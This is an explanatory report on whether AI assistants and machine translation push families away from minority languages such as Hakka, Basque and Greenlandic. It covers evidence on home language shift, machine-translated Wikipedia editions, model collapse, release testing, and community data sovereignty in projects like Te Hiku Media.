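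Minority-language broadcasters may also have little effect because they offer so few hours. The Upper Sorbian television service makes one 30-minute programme a month, or six hours a year. An average Icelandic child meets six hours of English in four days. The Ladin service has 100 hours of television a year, about 16 minutes a day, while Basque has a channel that runs around the clock. A survey of twelve minorities in northern and eastern Europe who speak languages related to Finnish found that many had hardly any media in their own language. A weak effect from so little broadcasting would not show that a full supply of programmes, games and assistants would also fail.

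When Fishman published his scale in 1991, he could reasonably treat television as something outside family life, which the family watched together for part of the evening. Some Icelandic children now spend half their language time in English, and many start on phones or tablets before they can form a sentence. A child alone with a tablet at home is not talking with her family, so she may spend on the screen the hours that Fishman counted on for passing on the language. David Cunliffe, a researcher on minority languages and technology, concluded in 2019 that social media were already influencing whether minority languages survive and tended to strengthen the dominant ones.

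The Icelandic evidence fits Fishman's view but is not a strong test of it, because English was still a fairly small part of the average child's day and the children's homes and schools used Icelandic. The project is even weaker evidence about homes where parents use both languages and could easily drift towards one. These are the level 6b homes, where the claim about AI matters most.

### What would show that switching had reached the home

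To learn whether an assistant has changed the language a family speaks at home, a researcher should listen to what people say when nobody is talking to the assistant. In a family that spoke mostly Hakka before it got an assistant that works well only in Mandarin, she might observe any of the following.

| Observation | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The child picks up Mandarin words from the assistant | She is learning Mandarin, which need not cost her any Hakka |
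| The family speaks Mandarin to the assistant and Hakka to one another | The habit has stayed with the machine |
| Children who used to speak Hakka together now speak Mandarin, even with the assistant switched off | Switching has reached the home |
| Parents who speak Hakka to the older child speak Mandarin to the new baby | Transmission is breaking down |

The last two would not show that the assistant was the cause. Children often start using the language of school at home as they get older, and families who are already moving to Mandarin may be more eager to buy a Mandarin assistant. Researchers would need to record talk in each home before and after the family gets the assistant, and compare it with talk in similar homes without one.

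Researchers could avoid bringing Mandarin into any home by recruiting families that already have a Mandarin assistant and giving a good Hakka one to half of them, chosen at random. The other families would get a Hakka assistant when the study ended. With everyone's consent, each child could wear a small recorder for a few days a year, and the researchers would measure what share of the child's remarks to relatives are in Hakka. If that share fell from 70% to 50% over two years in homes that kept the Mandarin assistant, and from 70% to 62% in homes with the Hakka one, the assistant's language would account for 12 points of the larger fall. The other 8 points would have happened with either assistant, because of school, friends and age.

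Few families would have a baby during such a study, so measuring the effect on transmission would take a larger survey. Researchers could ask parents with two children which language they spoke to each in the first three years. Younger children often hear more of the dominant language anyway, because an older sibling brings it home from school. Researchers would therefore need to compare families whose second child was born before they had an assistant with families whose second child was born after. If the gap between first and second children is wider in the families who already had an assistant, and widest where the assistant does not work in the minority language, the assistant has probably begun to change which language parents speak to their children.

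## How pressure from AI differs from that of schools, employers and broadcasters

Most of the evidence that a dominant language can displace a smaller one concerns schools and labour markets, and a little concerns television. It applies to AI only to the extent that an assistant affects people in a similar way. The table compares the pressures on a bilingual who would rather stick to the minority language.

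| Source of pressure | What keeping to the minority language can cost | Who notices the choice | Who can relieve the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | Lower marks and, in some places, punishment | Classmates, teachers, parents | A government, over many years |
| Employer | The job, or part of the pay | Colleagues and customers | Each employer separately, or a law |
| Broadcaster | Programmes one would have enjoyed | Whoever is in the room | A broadcaster with money for enough hours |
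| Stranger who speaks only the dominant language | An awkward change of language | The stranger | The stranger, by learning the language |
| AI assistant | A worse answer or more effort | Often nobody | The provider, for every user at once |

### Why AI is a weaker pressure

French teachers could punish a child for speaking Occitan, and a Mexican employer can turn away someone who speaks no Spanish. An assistant that handles Hakka badly has no such power over its user, who loses some time but can still ask another person. The harm is greater when someone with power over the speaker uses the assistant. If a firm interviews applicants with an assistant that misinterprets spoken Hakka, a Hakka speaker may be denied a job. That pressure comes from the employer, so the older evidence on employers applies to it directly.

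The claim about AI depends on people being bilingual, and most of them became bilingual at school. A small child in Taiwan might pick up some Mandarin from a voice assistant, as Albanians picked up Italian from television, but she will learn it at school anyway.

Social discomfort discourages people from using a minority language with strangers, but it need not do so with machines. Bilinguals in the Basque Country often start conversations in Spanish to avoid an awkward change of language. Sperlich and Uriarte (2019), in *The economics of minority language use*, add that people who learned Basque at school often hide it because they feel insecure and do not regard themselves as authentic speakers. A nervous learner might well speak more Basque to an assistant than to a shopkeeper.

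A company can also add Basque to an assistant for all its users in one update, while an adult needs years to learn it. In the game described earlier, assistants that understood only Spanish cut the share of bilinguals who open in Basque from 42% to 21%. If those assistants began greeting people in Basque, the share would return to 42%, but only if people noticed and dropped the old habit. School reform is far slower. In Catalonia, ten years of bilingual teaching raised native Spanish speakers' Catalan by about one point on a ten-point scale.

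People also tend to type to a chatbot alone, whereas in a school hundreds of children change language together and hear one another do it. Models in which a language reaches a tipping point assume that each person who changes makes others more likely to follow. A woman who asks a chatbot about her taxes in Mandarin sets no example, because her neighbours never find out. This is probably the biggest reason to expect less pressure from AI than from schools, although it does not apply to a voice assistant that a whole family uses.

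It also does not apply to text used outside the phone. If she has the assistant draft a notice for the temple, her neighbours will read Mandarin where they expected Hakka. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) raises a related worry that communities relying heavily on translation could end up with an impoverished language if machines translate their most valued texts.

### Why AI may be harder to resist

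Privacy also has disadvantages for the minority language. The bans on German in American schools and on Kurdish in Turkey gave some families something to resist. When an assistant fails in Hakka, there is no ban to resist, and each person who types in Mandarin instead has a sensible reason. In this respect AI resembles the French schools of 1833, which seem to have changed how people spoke largely because so many wanted an education. The change is also hard to see, since Basque surveyors who listen to conversations in the street would miss a move to Spanish on people's phones.

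The other difference that makes AI more worrying is that a few companies set the language options for many countries. Catalonia's government could change the language of its own schools within a few years of the dictatorship's end, but it cannot order a foreign company to improve an assistant's Catalan in the same way. This concentration can also help. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes a single translation model that Meta built for many languages, most of whose communities could never have paid for a model of their own.

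Bulgaria shows how far speakers of a mid-sized language can free themselves from this dependence. Bulgarian has about six million speakers and is the country's official language, so nobody expects parents to stop passing it on. In 2024 INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, released BgGPT, an AI model designed for Bulgarian. For *Multilingualism and AI*, Tsvetkova and Stoicheva interviewed ten Bulgarian educators and researchers from language teaching, the social sciences and information technology in the first half of 2025. They asked them to compare BgGPT with tools such as ChatGPT.

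The interviewees generally found AI useful because it saved them time, helped with translation and language learning, and gave them access to more information. They also worried about inaccuracies, relying on AI too much, and the dominance of English-language content, which they feared AI would strengthen. The ten interviewees were volunteers who answered an email, so their answers don't show how common these views are. They gave opinions and didn't report which language they use with AI. Kurshumova (2025), in *Prevailing Sentiments Among Bulgarian Teachers and University Professors*, surveyed 3,195 educators from every district of Bulgaria and found similarly moderate views of AI's benefits and harms, though her survey was about education in general.

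Bulgarian officials and journalists present BgGPT as a matter of national independence. *INSAIT has presented BgGPT 3.0* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster BNR, calls the latest version strategically important for the country's sovereignty in AI. But INSAIT built that version by further training Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Although Google cannot switch off a copy that INSAIT runs itself, INSAIT's next version depends on some large company continuing to release good open models.

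A national model can also trail international ones. *Large Language Models and Bulgarian Literature* (Marinov, 2026) tested four systems on the literature questions from five years of Bulgaria's national exam for seventh-graders, running each system three times. Marinov had expected BgGPT, the model adapted to Bulgarian, to do best, but it scored 68.8%, behind Gemini (88.1%) and ChatGPT (86.0%) and ahead of Claude (61.4%). He used the free versions available in July 2026, and the questions test knowledge of books as well as of the language. Still, a Bulgarian pupil who wants the right answer has a reason to choose Gemini or ChatGPT, both American products, over BgGPT.

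Bulgarian is itself a dominant language for speakers of Bulgaria's minority languages. In the 2021 census, 8.7% of the population gave Turkish as their language and 3.9% gave Romani. For a Romani-speaking family, an AI assistant that improves only in Bulgarian widens the gap between its Bulgarian and its Romani.

### How translation could relieve the pressure

If good translation lets a Hakka speaker read any website, fill in any form and talk to any clerk, she gains less from switching to Mandarin. Translation software might make the dominant language less necessary, which schools and employers have rarely done.

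There is good evidence that translation can stand in for a shared language. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* found that exports on a large digital trading platform rose by 10.9% when it introduced a new machine translation system. Buyers and sellers who had not understood each other could now trade without either learning a language. Translation can also give writers more readers. An Igbo speaker whom Meta's researchers consulted urged them to improve translation for his language, so that more people could produce cultural knowledge in Igbo and others could learn about his culture on sites such as Wikipedia.

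The effect on parents' choices is less obvious, because translation lowers the practical value of both the local and the dominant language. Suppose a couple in a Hakka-speaking town is deciding which language to speak to their baby, and we score each option with invented figures. The points for Mandarin count only the advantage of hearing it from birth, because the child will learn it at school anyway.

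| What the child would gain | No good translation | Good translation that includes Hakka | Good translation that leaves Hakka out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin at home: school and jobs | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Mandarin at home: information and services | 20 | 4 | 26 |
| Mandarin at home: talking to strangers | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| **Mandarin, total** | **60** | **34** | **66** |
| Hakka at home: family and belonging | 30 | 30 | 30 |
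| Hakka at home: jobs that need a Hakka speaker | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Hakka at home: talking to neighbours | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| **Hakka, total** | **50** | **42** | **50** |

Without translation, Mandarin scores 10 points higher than Hakka. Good translation that includes Hakka lowers Mandarin's score by 26 points and Hakka's by only 8, which puts Hakka ahead by 8. Translation that works between Mandarin and English but not in Hakka widens Mandarin's lead to 16 points, because it opens the English-speaking world to anyone who knows Mandarin. Most endangered languages are now closer to this last case, because the recent gains in translation that researchers have measured are in national languages such as Fijian.

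The result depends heavily on the 30 points for family and belonging, which translation cannot provide. A couple who gave family and belonging only 20 points would still choose Mandarin after good translation arrived, by 34 points to 32. Translation therefore helps a language most where parents want to keep it for its own sake but feel they would lose too much by doing so. It could harm a language that people keep mainly because it earns them money.

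### What has happened to the demand for languages

Some evidence supports that last possibility. The Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Employment of translators fared worse where more people took up the app. Places that use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways, so the researchers also used a statistical method meant to isolate its effect, and ran checks that should have found no effect if the app was the real cause. Better machine translation reduced employers' demand for all five languages they examined: Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) summarises the work.

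In an essay on the study, Frey estimates the effect at about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than otherwise expected, mostly jobs that were never created. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of American translators and interpreters rose steeply until around 2010 and then barely grew, and their pay began to fall relative to the average at about the same time. The newspaper identifies a second turning point when chatbots arrived. Frey adds that employers in computing and engineering kept asking for language skills in job advertisements more than employers in other fields did.

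The effect of AI depends on which languages it covers. When Google introduced a much better neural translation system, translation jobs on a large freelancing platform fell considerably for the languages it covered, according to *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*. Standardised work declined more than creative work. Translators of languages that Google had left out would have been safer for the time being. Poor coverage therefore protects a few jobs that depend on knowing a small language, but its other speakers go without the benefits of translation.

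These studies measure which languages employers want, not which languages parents speak to their children. Spanish is the exception among the five languages because millions of American families speak it at home, and a fall in demand gives them one less reason to pass it on. The Mexican study of Indigenous languages suggests that this reason matters little, since a language's usefulness for finding work was associated with only slightly more transmission in the countryside and no more in towns. If American families behave similarly, losing the whole job advantage of Spanish would barely reduce transmission.

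Students may also be losing interest in foreign languages, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. AAC&U's *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that enrolments in foreign-language courses at American universities are undergoing some of their biggest declines. *Will AI kill English classes?* (Peng, 2026) describes a Chinese university that will replace English lessons with courses in intercultural communication, on the grounds that translation tools now bridge the language barrier. The commentator Ma Jiangbo lists several more Chinese universities that are closing or merging language programmes, and blames AI, in *这是今年跌得最惨的专业* ("The degree that fell hardest this year", 2026).

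Ma's own figures suggest that the problem predates chatbots. Among language students who graduated in 2023, 84.5% had found a job or a place in further study, 1.9 percentage points below the national average. They entered university before chatbots existed and were looking for work within months of ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can have had little effect on their prospects, though earlier translation software may have had more. The Chinese newspaper *Southern Weekly* called AI "only a catalyst" in an August 2026 headline on the same decline.

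### Newcomers

A minority language needs some people to learn it as adults, especially those who move into its area or marry into its families. AI translation weakens their reason to do so. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Mandarin speaker moves to a Hakka-speaking town, where learning Hakka would take 12 points of effort and bring her 9 points of benefit from talking to neighbours and 6 at work. She learns it because the benefit exceeds the effort. If translation reduces those benefits to 5 and 2, the effort exceeds the benefit, and she relies on her phone to translate instead.

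In *The Eternal Value of Learning Languages*, Oustinoff quotes the linguist Nicholas Ostler's prediction that learning a foreign language would become "an unnecessary chore, except for specialists and enthusiasts". Oustinoff disagrees, citing Nelson Mandela's remark that talking to a man in his own language goes to his heart. Plenty of people will still learn languages for that reason, but someone who needs a language only to deal with a landlord may not.

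The little evidence on newcomers does not yet support Ostler. In *The use of language technologies in forced migration*, Yudytska and Androutsopoulos interviewed six Ukrainians in Austria in February 2024, who had all been there for less than two years. They relied on translation tools for everyday problems, yet all six were learning German. Five were taking classes, and the sixth, who was looking after a baby, studied from her husband's textbook. Four said they sometimes preferred speaking English with Austrians to using the tools, which suggests that people who share another language will not always choose translation.

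Five of the six participants had volunteered because they were keen to discuss these tools, and the sixth was a volunteer's husband. That makes their continued effort to learn German more striking, but they had strong reasons to learn it because Austrian employers and officials use German. A newcomer to a Welsh-speaking village can already talk to everyone in English, as a Mandarin speaker in the Hakka town can in Mandarin. Translation makes less difference to them because they could always get by without the local language. It matters more for a newcomer who speaks neither the local language nor the dominant one. A Vietnamese woman who marries into a Hakka-speaking family may once have had to learn Hakka to talk to her mother-in-law, but now she can use a translation app on her phone.

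If a woman who marries into a Hakka-speaking family never learns Hakka, her children will have at most one parent who speaks it. In the Mexican study, this was associated with a larger drop in the chance that children spoke the language than any other factor. A small fall in the number of spouses who learn the language could therefore cancel much of the benefit of translation for couples who already speak it. The change would appear early in language classes. A council could ask newcomers who drop out of Hakka lessons, or never sign up, whether they feel a translation app is enough.

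## When poor AI support does more harm than none

Translation can relieve the pressure on a small language only if it is good. Bad translation sounds harmless, because a Hakka speaker can ignore it and carry on in Mandarin, as she would have done without it. But people who can't read Hakka can use the same software to publish in it, and they won't notice the mistakes. The damage can then build up in four steps:

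1. People who do not speak a language publish machine-made text in it, often meaning well.
2. Too few speakers are online to correct or delete the text.
3. The bad text becomes a large part of everything online in the language.
4. Developers train new models on what is online, and those models write the language badly too.

Poor machine translation lets outsiders publish more bad text in a language. Without any machine translation, the language would have very little text online, but its speakers would have written most of it.

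### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic, the official language of Greenland, has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders contributed to its Wikipedia edition in two decades. Outsiders filled much of it with machine translations containing grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims, according to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on a 2025 investigation by the magazine MIT Technology Review. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who did not speak it. The magazine reported that he began by deleting almost everything.

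On 12 September 2025 the Wikimedia Language Committee, which oversees Wikipedia's language editions, still accepted a proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. In its statement, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee said that the edition had hardly grown in five years and that most of its articles were short or unintelligible. One active administrator had been left to find and delete the nonsense. The committee also cited the risk of harm to the language and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland. Any remaining content was to go to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions, in case a community wants to start again.

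The machine text came first from experimental Greenlandic translation software and later from tools such as Google Translate, so the problem is older than chatbots. The better tools did not solve it, because they still produced nonsense and were easier to get.

The first two steps are well documented in this case. The third is likely, since Wikipedia can be one of the largest collections of text in a language this size. The fourth is a prediction. Eurac Research describes a "doom loop" in which bad articles make the next translation system worse, but neither it nor the committee shows that these pages made any particular system worse. Deleting the pages does not fully remove the risk, because developers may already have copied them.

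### Machine text in other small Wikipedias

Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the longer pages in Inuktitut, a language of Arctic Canada related to Greenlandic, contained machine-translated passages. These estimates show that the problem is large, but they are imprecise because machine translation is hard to identify with certainty and the estimates came from people who were looking for it.

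Other editions grew because of bots, which are programs that fill in a template from a database. Between January 2018 and March 2021, the Low German Wikipedia grew from 27,342 to 85,467 articles, while its active users rose only from 52 to 70. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's own newspaper, reviews a study that attributes much of this growth to bots. The study found that bots had written over half the articles in every minority-language edition it examined except Ladin. The reviewer adds that many consider the study's publisher predatory, meaning that it publishes papers for a fee with little checking.

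In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran every Wikipedia edition except English through filters of the kind developers use to clean web text. The filters deleted characters from the wrong alphabet, exact copies of other articles, and near copies, removing 29% of all articles. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact copies, many of which contained only the word for "Reference". The filters also removed 80% of the 6.1 million articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. An earlier estimate was that bots had written 99% of the articles in that edition.

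Bot-written articles do a different kind of harm from bad translations. A bot's sentence about the population of a Philippine region may be correct, but the next article repeats it with another name and number. These articles inflate the apparent size of the language online, which can mislead planners. Researchers who sort languages into six resource classes use the number of Wikipedia articles as a measure of available text, which is probably why Cebuano ranks among the better-resourced languages.

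A thin edition may also affect how people regard the language. The Low German study raises the concern that short, empty articles create "perceptions that these languages are unrefined, unsophisticated, and second-rate", but it offers no evidence that readers react this way. If they do, it would matter to parents who are already wondering what the language is worth to their children.

Small languages do not always have bad Wikipedias. Tatariya and colleagues placed the editions of 113 of the least-resourced languages in their cleanest group, and suggest that dedicated communities maintain them. However, their filters detect repetition and foreign scripts, not bad grammar, so they could rate an edition full of unique articles in broken Greenlandic as clean.

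### What later models learn from it

Bad Wikipedia articles can easily end up in the training data of new language models. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022) found that almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models include every article, whatever its quality. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024), a study of the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, cites earlier work in which models trained on bot-written or template-translated articles did worse than models trained on articles written by people.

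Tatariya and colleagues tested this in 50 languages. For each language they trained two small models from scratch, one on the whole Wikipedia and one on the filtered version, and compared how well the models sorted texts by topic. In most languages the scores differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the second model was trained on less text. When the researchers deleted the same amount of text at random, scores fell. The text the filters removed was therefore mostly useless for this purpose. In Cebuano, removing it improved the score by 12%.

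That experiment covers a single round of training. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had two openly available models write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of each model on its own passages, had the copy write 50,000 more, and repeated this ten times. Rare forms disappeared before common ones. The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, as two sentences about handing something to someone usually do. This score rose to 0.47 in the third round but fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a developer who checked only after three rounds would have thought that the machine text was helping.

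The structure held up when the researchers kept only the most useful 70% of passages, judged by whether another model could answer questions from them, summarise them and find them consistent. Keeping a random 70% did not preserve it. For Greenlandic, speakers would have to judge the passages, since AI graders are least reliable in low-resource languages.

The languages in this experiment were English, German and Turkish, and each round used only machine-made text. In reality people keep writing, and some researchers have found that models stabilise after several rounds. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that this is less reassuring for a small language, because the same amount of machine text makes up a much larger share of its text. Adding 10,000 machine-made pages to 10 million human ones makes the total 0.1% machine-made, while adding them to 20,000 human pages makes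 it a third.

Jarvis and colleagues also apply a theoretical model in which cutting a system's error to a tenth normally takes ten times as much data, or a hundred times as much if 10% of the data is synthetic. That much text might be available in English, but not in Greenlandic.

Jarvis and colleagues' own experiment only weakly supports their claim. They measured how well GPT-2, a model from 2019, predicted sentences in several languages, and then added sentences GPT-2 had generated. They expected the languages it had predicted worst to change most, but Swedish and Polish changed most, and both have plenty of text. They call the result preliminary and note that most research on this problem has used theoretical models, tightly controlled data or high-resource languages.

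All of these experiments measure models, so they do not show whether people who read a lot of bad machine-generated Greenlandic begin to write or speak that way.

### When the output is fluent

Machine-generated text with no mistakes can still make a language poorer if it always uses the most common option. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) describes her earlier experiments with translation into French, where "president" can be *président* or, for a woman, *présidente*. The systems used the masculine form too often because it was more common in their training data. After repeated training on machine output, *présidentes*, a rare but correct and useful plural for a group of women, disappeared altogether.

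Early evidence suggests that models also use a narrow vocabulary in smaller languages. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that three models used a less varied vocabulary than people did when writing in low-resource languages. The same four-word sequences kept recurring in 22% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's, but not in Claude's.

A newer model also produced text with little variety. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) describes asking Gemini 3.5 Flash for 1,000 five-word sentences in Minangkabau and Hitu, two languages of Indonesia. About a third of the word sequences in the first 100 Minangkabau sentences were both valid and distinct, compared with about 15% over all 1,000. Some decline is inevitable, because anyone who writes 1,000 short sentences will repeat themselves. But prompts built on human-compiled word lists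 gave more varied sentences throughout, so the model could produce more variety than it did without them.

The same tendency can favour one dialect over the others. Official Greenlandic is Kalaallisut, the west coast variety. People in the east speak Tunumiisut and those in the far north speak Inuktun, and neither group can easily understand Kalaallisut without learning it. Schools, the media and the government use only Kalaallisut. An excellent AI translator for Greenlandic would almost certainly write Kalaallisut too, because that is what people have published. It would help Greenlandic compete with Danish but add to the pressure on Tunumiisut.

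Not everyone would call this harm. Eurac Research grants that a common standard may make communication easier, and Vanmassenhove accepts that other researchers might regard less varied language as more efficient. A Hakka schoolbook also has to choose a spelling, but a school board can print separate Sixian and Hailu editions, and parents can complain to it. If an assistant answers everyone in Sixian, a Hailu speaker may conclude that her own dialect is incorrect.

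Researchers can also easily miss the loss of variety if they compare one machine text with one human text. A model is trained on text by millions of writers, so a single letter it drafts may have a richer vocabulary than one a farmer would write. But ten letters from the model would be much more alike than letters from ten farmers. Vanmassenhove therefore thinks researchers should measure variety across many texts and over time.

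There is a little evidence that people's writing is changing. After chatbots became public, words such as "delve" and "crucial" suddenly became much more common in the abstracts of English-language medical papers. This is probably because researchers let chatbots draft or edit their text, which doesn't show that they have adopted the words themselves. Vanmassenhove considers the long-term effect on human language unsettled.

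### Is flawed text better than none?

Jarvis and colleagues concede that synthetic text in a small language is probably better than letting the language fall further behind in the data. If other languages' share of the training text is growing, a community that refuses to use synthetic text may end up with models that can barely handle its language.

The Wikipedia edition in Acehnese, another language of Indonesia, gives this view some support. It has only about 13,000 articles, and the filters removed over half of them. A small model trained from scratch on the remaining articles scored 0.12 lower than one trained on all of them, so even repetitive text was useful. But when Tatariya and colleagues started from a larger model that had already learned other languages, training on the filtered text scored 0.08 higher. The second result is more relevant because developers usually add a small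 language to an existing model. Flawed text seems to help most when a developer has nothing else to start from.

A better argument for imperfect tools comes from Greenland itself. The newspaper Sermitsiaq has published its articles in both Danish and Greenlandic since 1958. Polar Journal's *greenlandic ai translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) reports that a Danish start-up trained a translator on 23,000 of these articles. The editor, Masaana Egede, thought the first version was quite bad and the second a little useful, but was astonished by the third. The newspaper's four translators now start from a machine draft and check it for errors. Egede said in 2024 that none of them had lost their jobs and that digital subscriptions had more than doubled.

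The translator still makes mistakes, but at the newspaper a professional sees them before readers do. On Wikipedia, people who could not read Greenlandic published whatever the software produced. Flawed output can therefore be better or worse than none, depending mainly on whether someone who knows the language catches the mistakes before publication.

| Use | Who would catch a mistake | When to release it |
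|---|---|---|
| A fluent speaker edits a machine draft | She would | Once it saves her time |
| An outsider reads a rough translation out of the language | Nobody, but the text goes no further | Once the meaning is usually right, with a warning |
| A learner practises with a chatbot | Nobody, and she may learn the mistake | Once speakers find hardly any errors |
| Someone publishes machine text in the language | Only a speaker who checks it | Once speakers can check every text |

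A company can therefore release some functions and hold back others. Models understand low-resource languages better than they write them, so an assistant could at first understand spoken Greenlandic but answer in Danish. This falls short of functional parity because the speaker still has to read Danish, but it puts no bad Greenlandic online.

### Tests before a release

Speakers should judge how often an assistant makes serious errors, which are those that change the meaning or that no speaker would accept as the language. The audit described earlier compares an assistant's performance in two languages, but a decision to release it needs a limit on serious errors. If speakers read 300 answers chosen at random and find no serious error, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. At three minutes an answer, that takes one person 15 hours. If they read only 30 and find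 none, the rate could still be as high as 10%, which is tolerable in a draft that a translator will correct but not in a language lesson.

The same speakers can test for variety by collecting a few hundred short texts from people of different ages and villages, having the model write about the same subjects, and counting the words and dialect forms that appear only in the people's texts. A developer who finds that every Hailu form is missing should offer the product as a Sixian assistant rather than a Hakka one.

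The software should also label its text as machine-made when producing it, because machine text is hard to sort out later. Jarvis and colleagues warn that programs for detecting it are unreliable and may throw out genuine but unusual writing. Filtering for one widely used English dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 offensive words, including pages where minorities had reclaimed those words. A small language has few genuine pages to lose. With labels, readers know to be careful and developers can leave the text out of training. But labels disappear when people copy and paste, so they cannot replace correction.

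The last test is whether enough people can correct the mistakes. Sermitsiaq's 23,000 articles over 20 years come to about 22 a week, or between five and six for each of four full-time translators. The Low German Wikipedia gained about 1,500 articles a month, or about five a week for each of its 70 active users. But these users were volunteers, and Wikipedia counts anyone who has made a single edit in the past month as active, so they could not be expected to check as many articles as professional translators produce.

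Before a company switches on a publishing tool, a community can work out how many articles it can check each week. Five volunteers who each give four hours a week and take ten minutes per article can check 120. If the tool is likely to bring in more than that, the company could limit how much people publish with it, pay more speakers to check, or wait. A single administrator giving the same four hours could check 24 a week, and none in the weeks when he was away.

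## Choosing what support to build, and who decides

If a community wants to limit how much machine text people publish in its language, somebody needs the authority to set the limit. The question of who decides comes up even earlier, when a company or university asks for recordings. People can refuse to hand over a recording, but they can't get it back once someone has trained a model on it and published the model. A planner should therefore find out who decides before choosing what to build.

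### Who can authorise a project, and who can stop it

Most projects ask each speaker for consent. Contributors to *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a collection of speech in Kenyan languages, had to read and agree to the terms before recording, and the project paid them. Individual consent covers the use of a speaker's own voice, but not what a company may do with the language, which she shares with its other speakers, or with a story her family regards as private.

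Data sovereignty is the principle that a people should govern data about itself, including recordings of its language, under its own laws and customs. A well-documented case is Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand collectively owned by five Māori tribes. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) describes how elders and other native speakers met in May 2013 and started the station's move to digital, to pass on the Māori spoken in their region. The station later digitised thousands of hours of archived recordings. Transcribing them by hand took so much work that in 2018 it began teaching computers to do it.

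Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and wrote a licence based on that principle. It does not publish its data but decides requests for access according to Māori custom, and any benefit must go back to the people the data came from. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, adds that anyone who wants to connect to Te Hiku's language software must first sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, for tracking people or for building their own Māori-language collections. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that Te Hiku also turned down corporate offers to buy its recordings.

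Te Hiku has had to ask permission too. In December 2023 it signed an agreement with the public broadcaster RNZ on the principles for using RNZ's old recordings. The national audiovisual archive, which holds them, then consulted the tribes. According to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), the three organisations accepted four conditions. Nobody may profit from the access, RNZ supplies only unrestricted material that it has already broadcast, Te Hiku may reuse it only in ways the parties have agreed, and a review will check how well the tools handle dialects and old names.

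The power to stop a project matters as much as the power to approve it. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) explains that Te Hiku's language specialists can hold back a speech recognition model even when its scores have improved. Over several versions, the model's word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, fell from 27% to 10%. One new version scored better than the last but no longer handled the local accent. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce *wh* as *h*, and the model had begun to transcribe *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The specialists refused to release it. They did accept a confusion between two tense markers, because the result was still grammatical.

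The engineers suspected that 930 hours of English recordings had caused the fault. They added about 90 hours of regionally varied speech and over 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. This fixed the fault and lowered the error rate further. A company that checked only the error rate would have released a model that garbled the speech of the elders who had approved the work.

Data sovereignty has limits in practice. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and Kukutai concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse. A contract binds only those who sign it. According to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University (2026), ChatGPT already writes fluent standard Māori because its makers scraped text and audio without permission. Some Māori also think the licences give too much away. The technologist Karaitiana Taiuru argues that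 they rest on a European view of property, and proposes five others based on Te Hiku's original.

An individual and a community can both have a claim to the same recording. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from recordings of one woman, Ngaringi Katipa. Under intellectual property law the voice is hers, but Keegan says that in the Māori view it is a treasure from her ancestors that belongs to the collective. He has not published the voice and is discussing its guardianship with her three tribes. A simple rule for such cases is that the speaker and the community must both agree, and either can stop the project.

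The Hakka have no tribe to consult, and a town council can speak for its residents but not for Hakka speakers elsewhere in Taiwan. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines on dialect data, notes that some dialects have advocacy groups, while for others researchers must find representative speakers through fieldwork. It's better to find representatives before a project has funding. For *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025), a project linked to Google, researchers invited Aboriginal scholars to advise them before securing funding. The researchers also decided against recording open-ended conversations, because an earlier project of that kind had gathered painful stories about dispossession and suicide.

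The agreement should specify what happens if a contributor withdraws consent. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) promises contributors that they can revoke their consent, but deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it. *Oral to Web* (2026), which recorded minority languages in Bangladesh, held meetings with community leaders first and then put the recordings on a public government website. It left community control and the right to withdraw for later phases, by which time other people may have copied the recordings.

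Communities disagree about whether to publish their data and models. Te Hiku argues that most Indigenous people lack the means to profit from open data, so publishing it mainly helps outsiders. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), a model for Luganda, a major Ugandan language, has an open licence because its makers want future generations to be able to use and edit it. The disagreement is largely about who has the computers and engineers to use openly published data and models.

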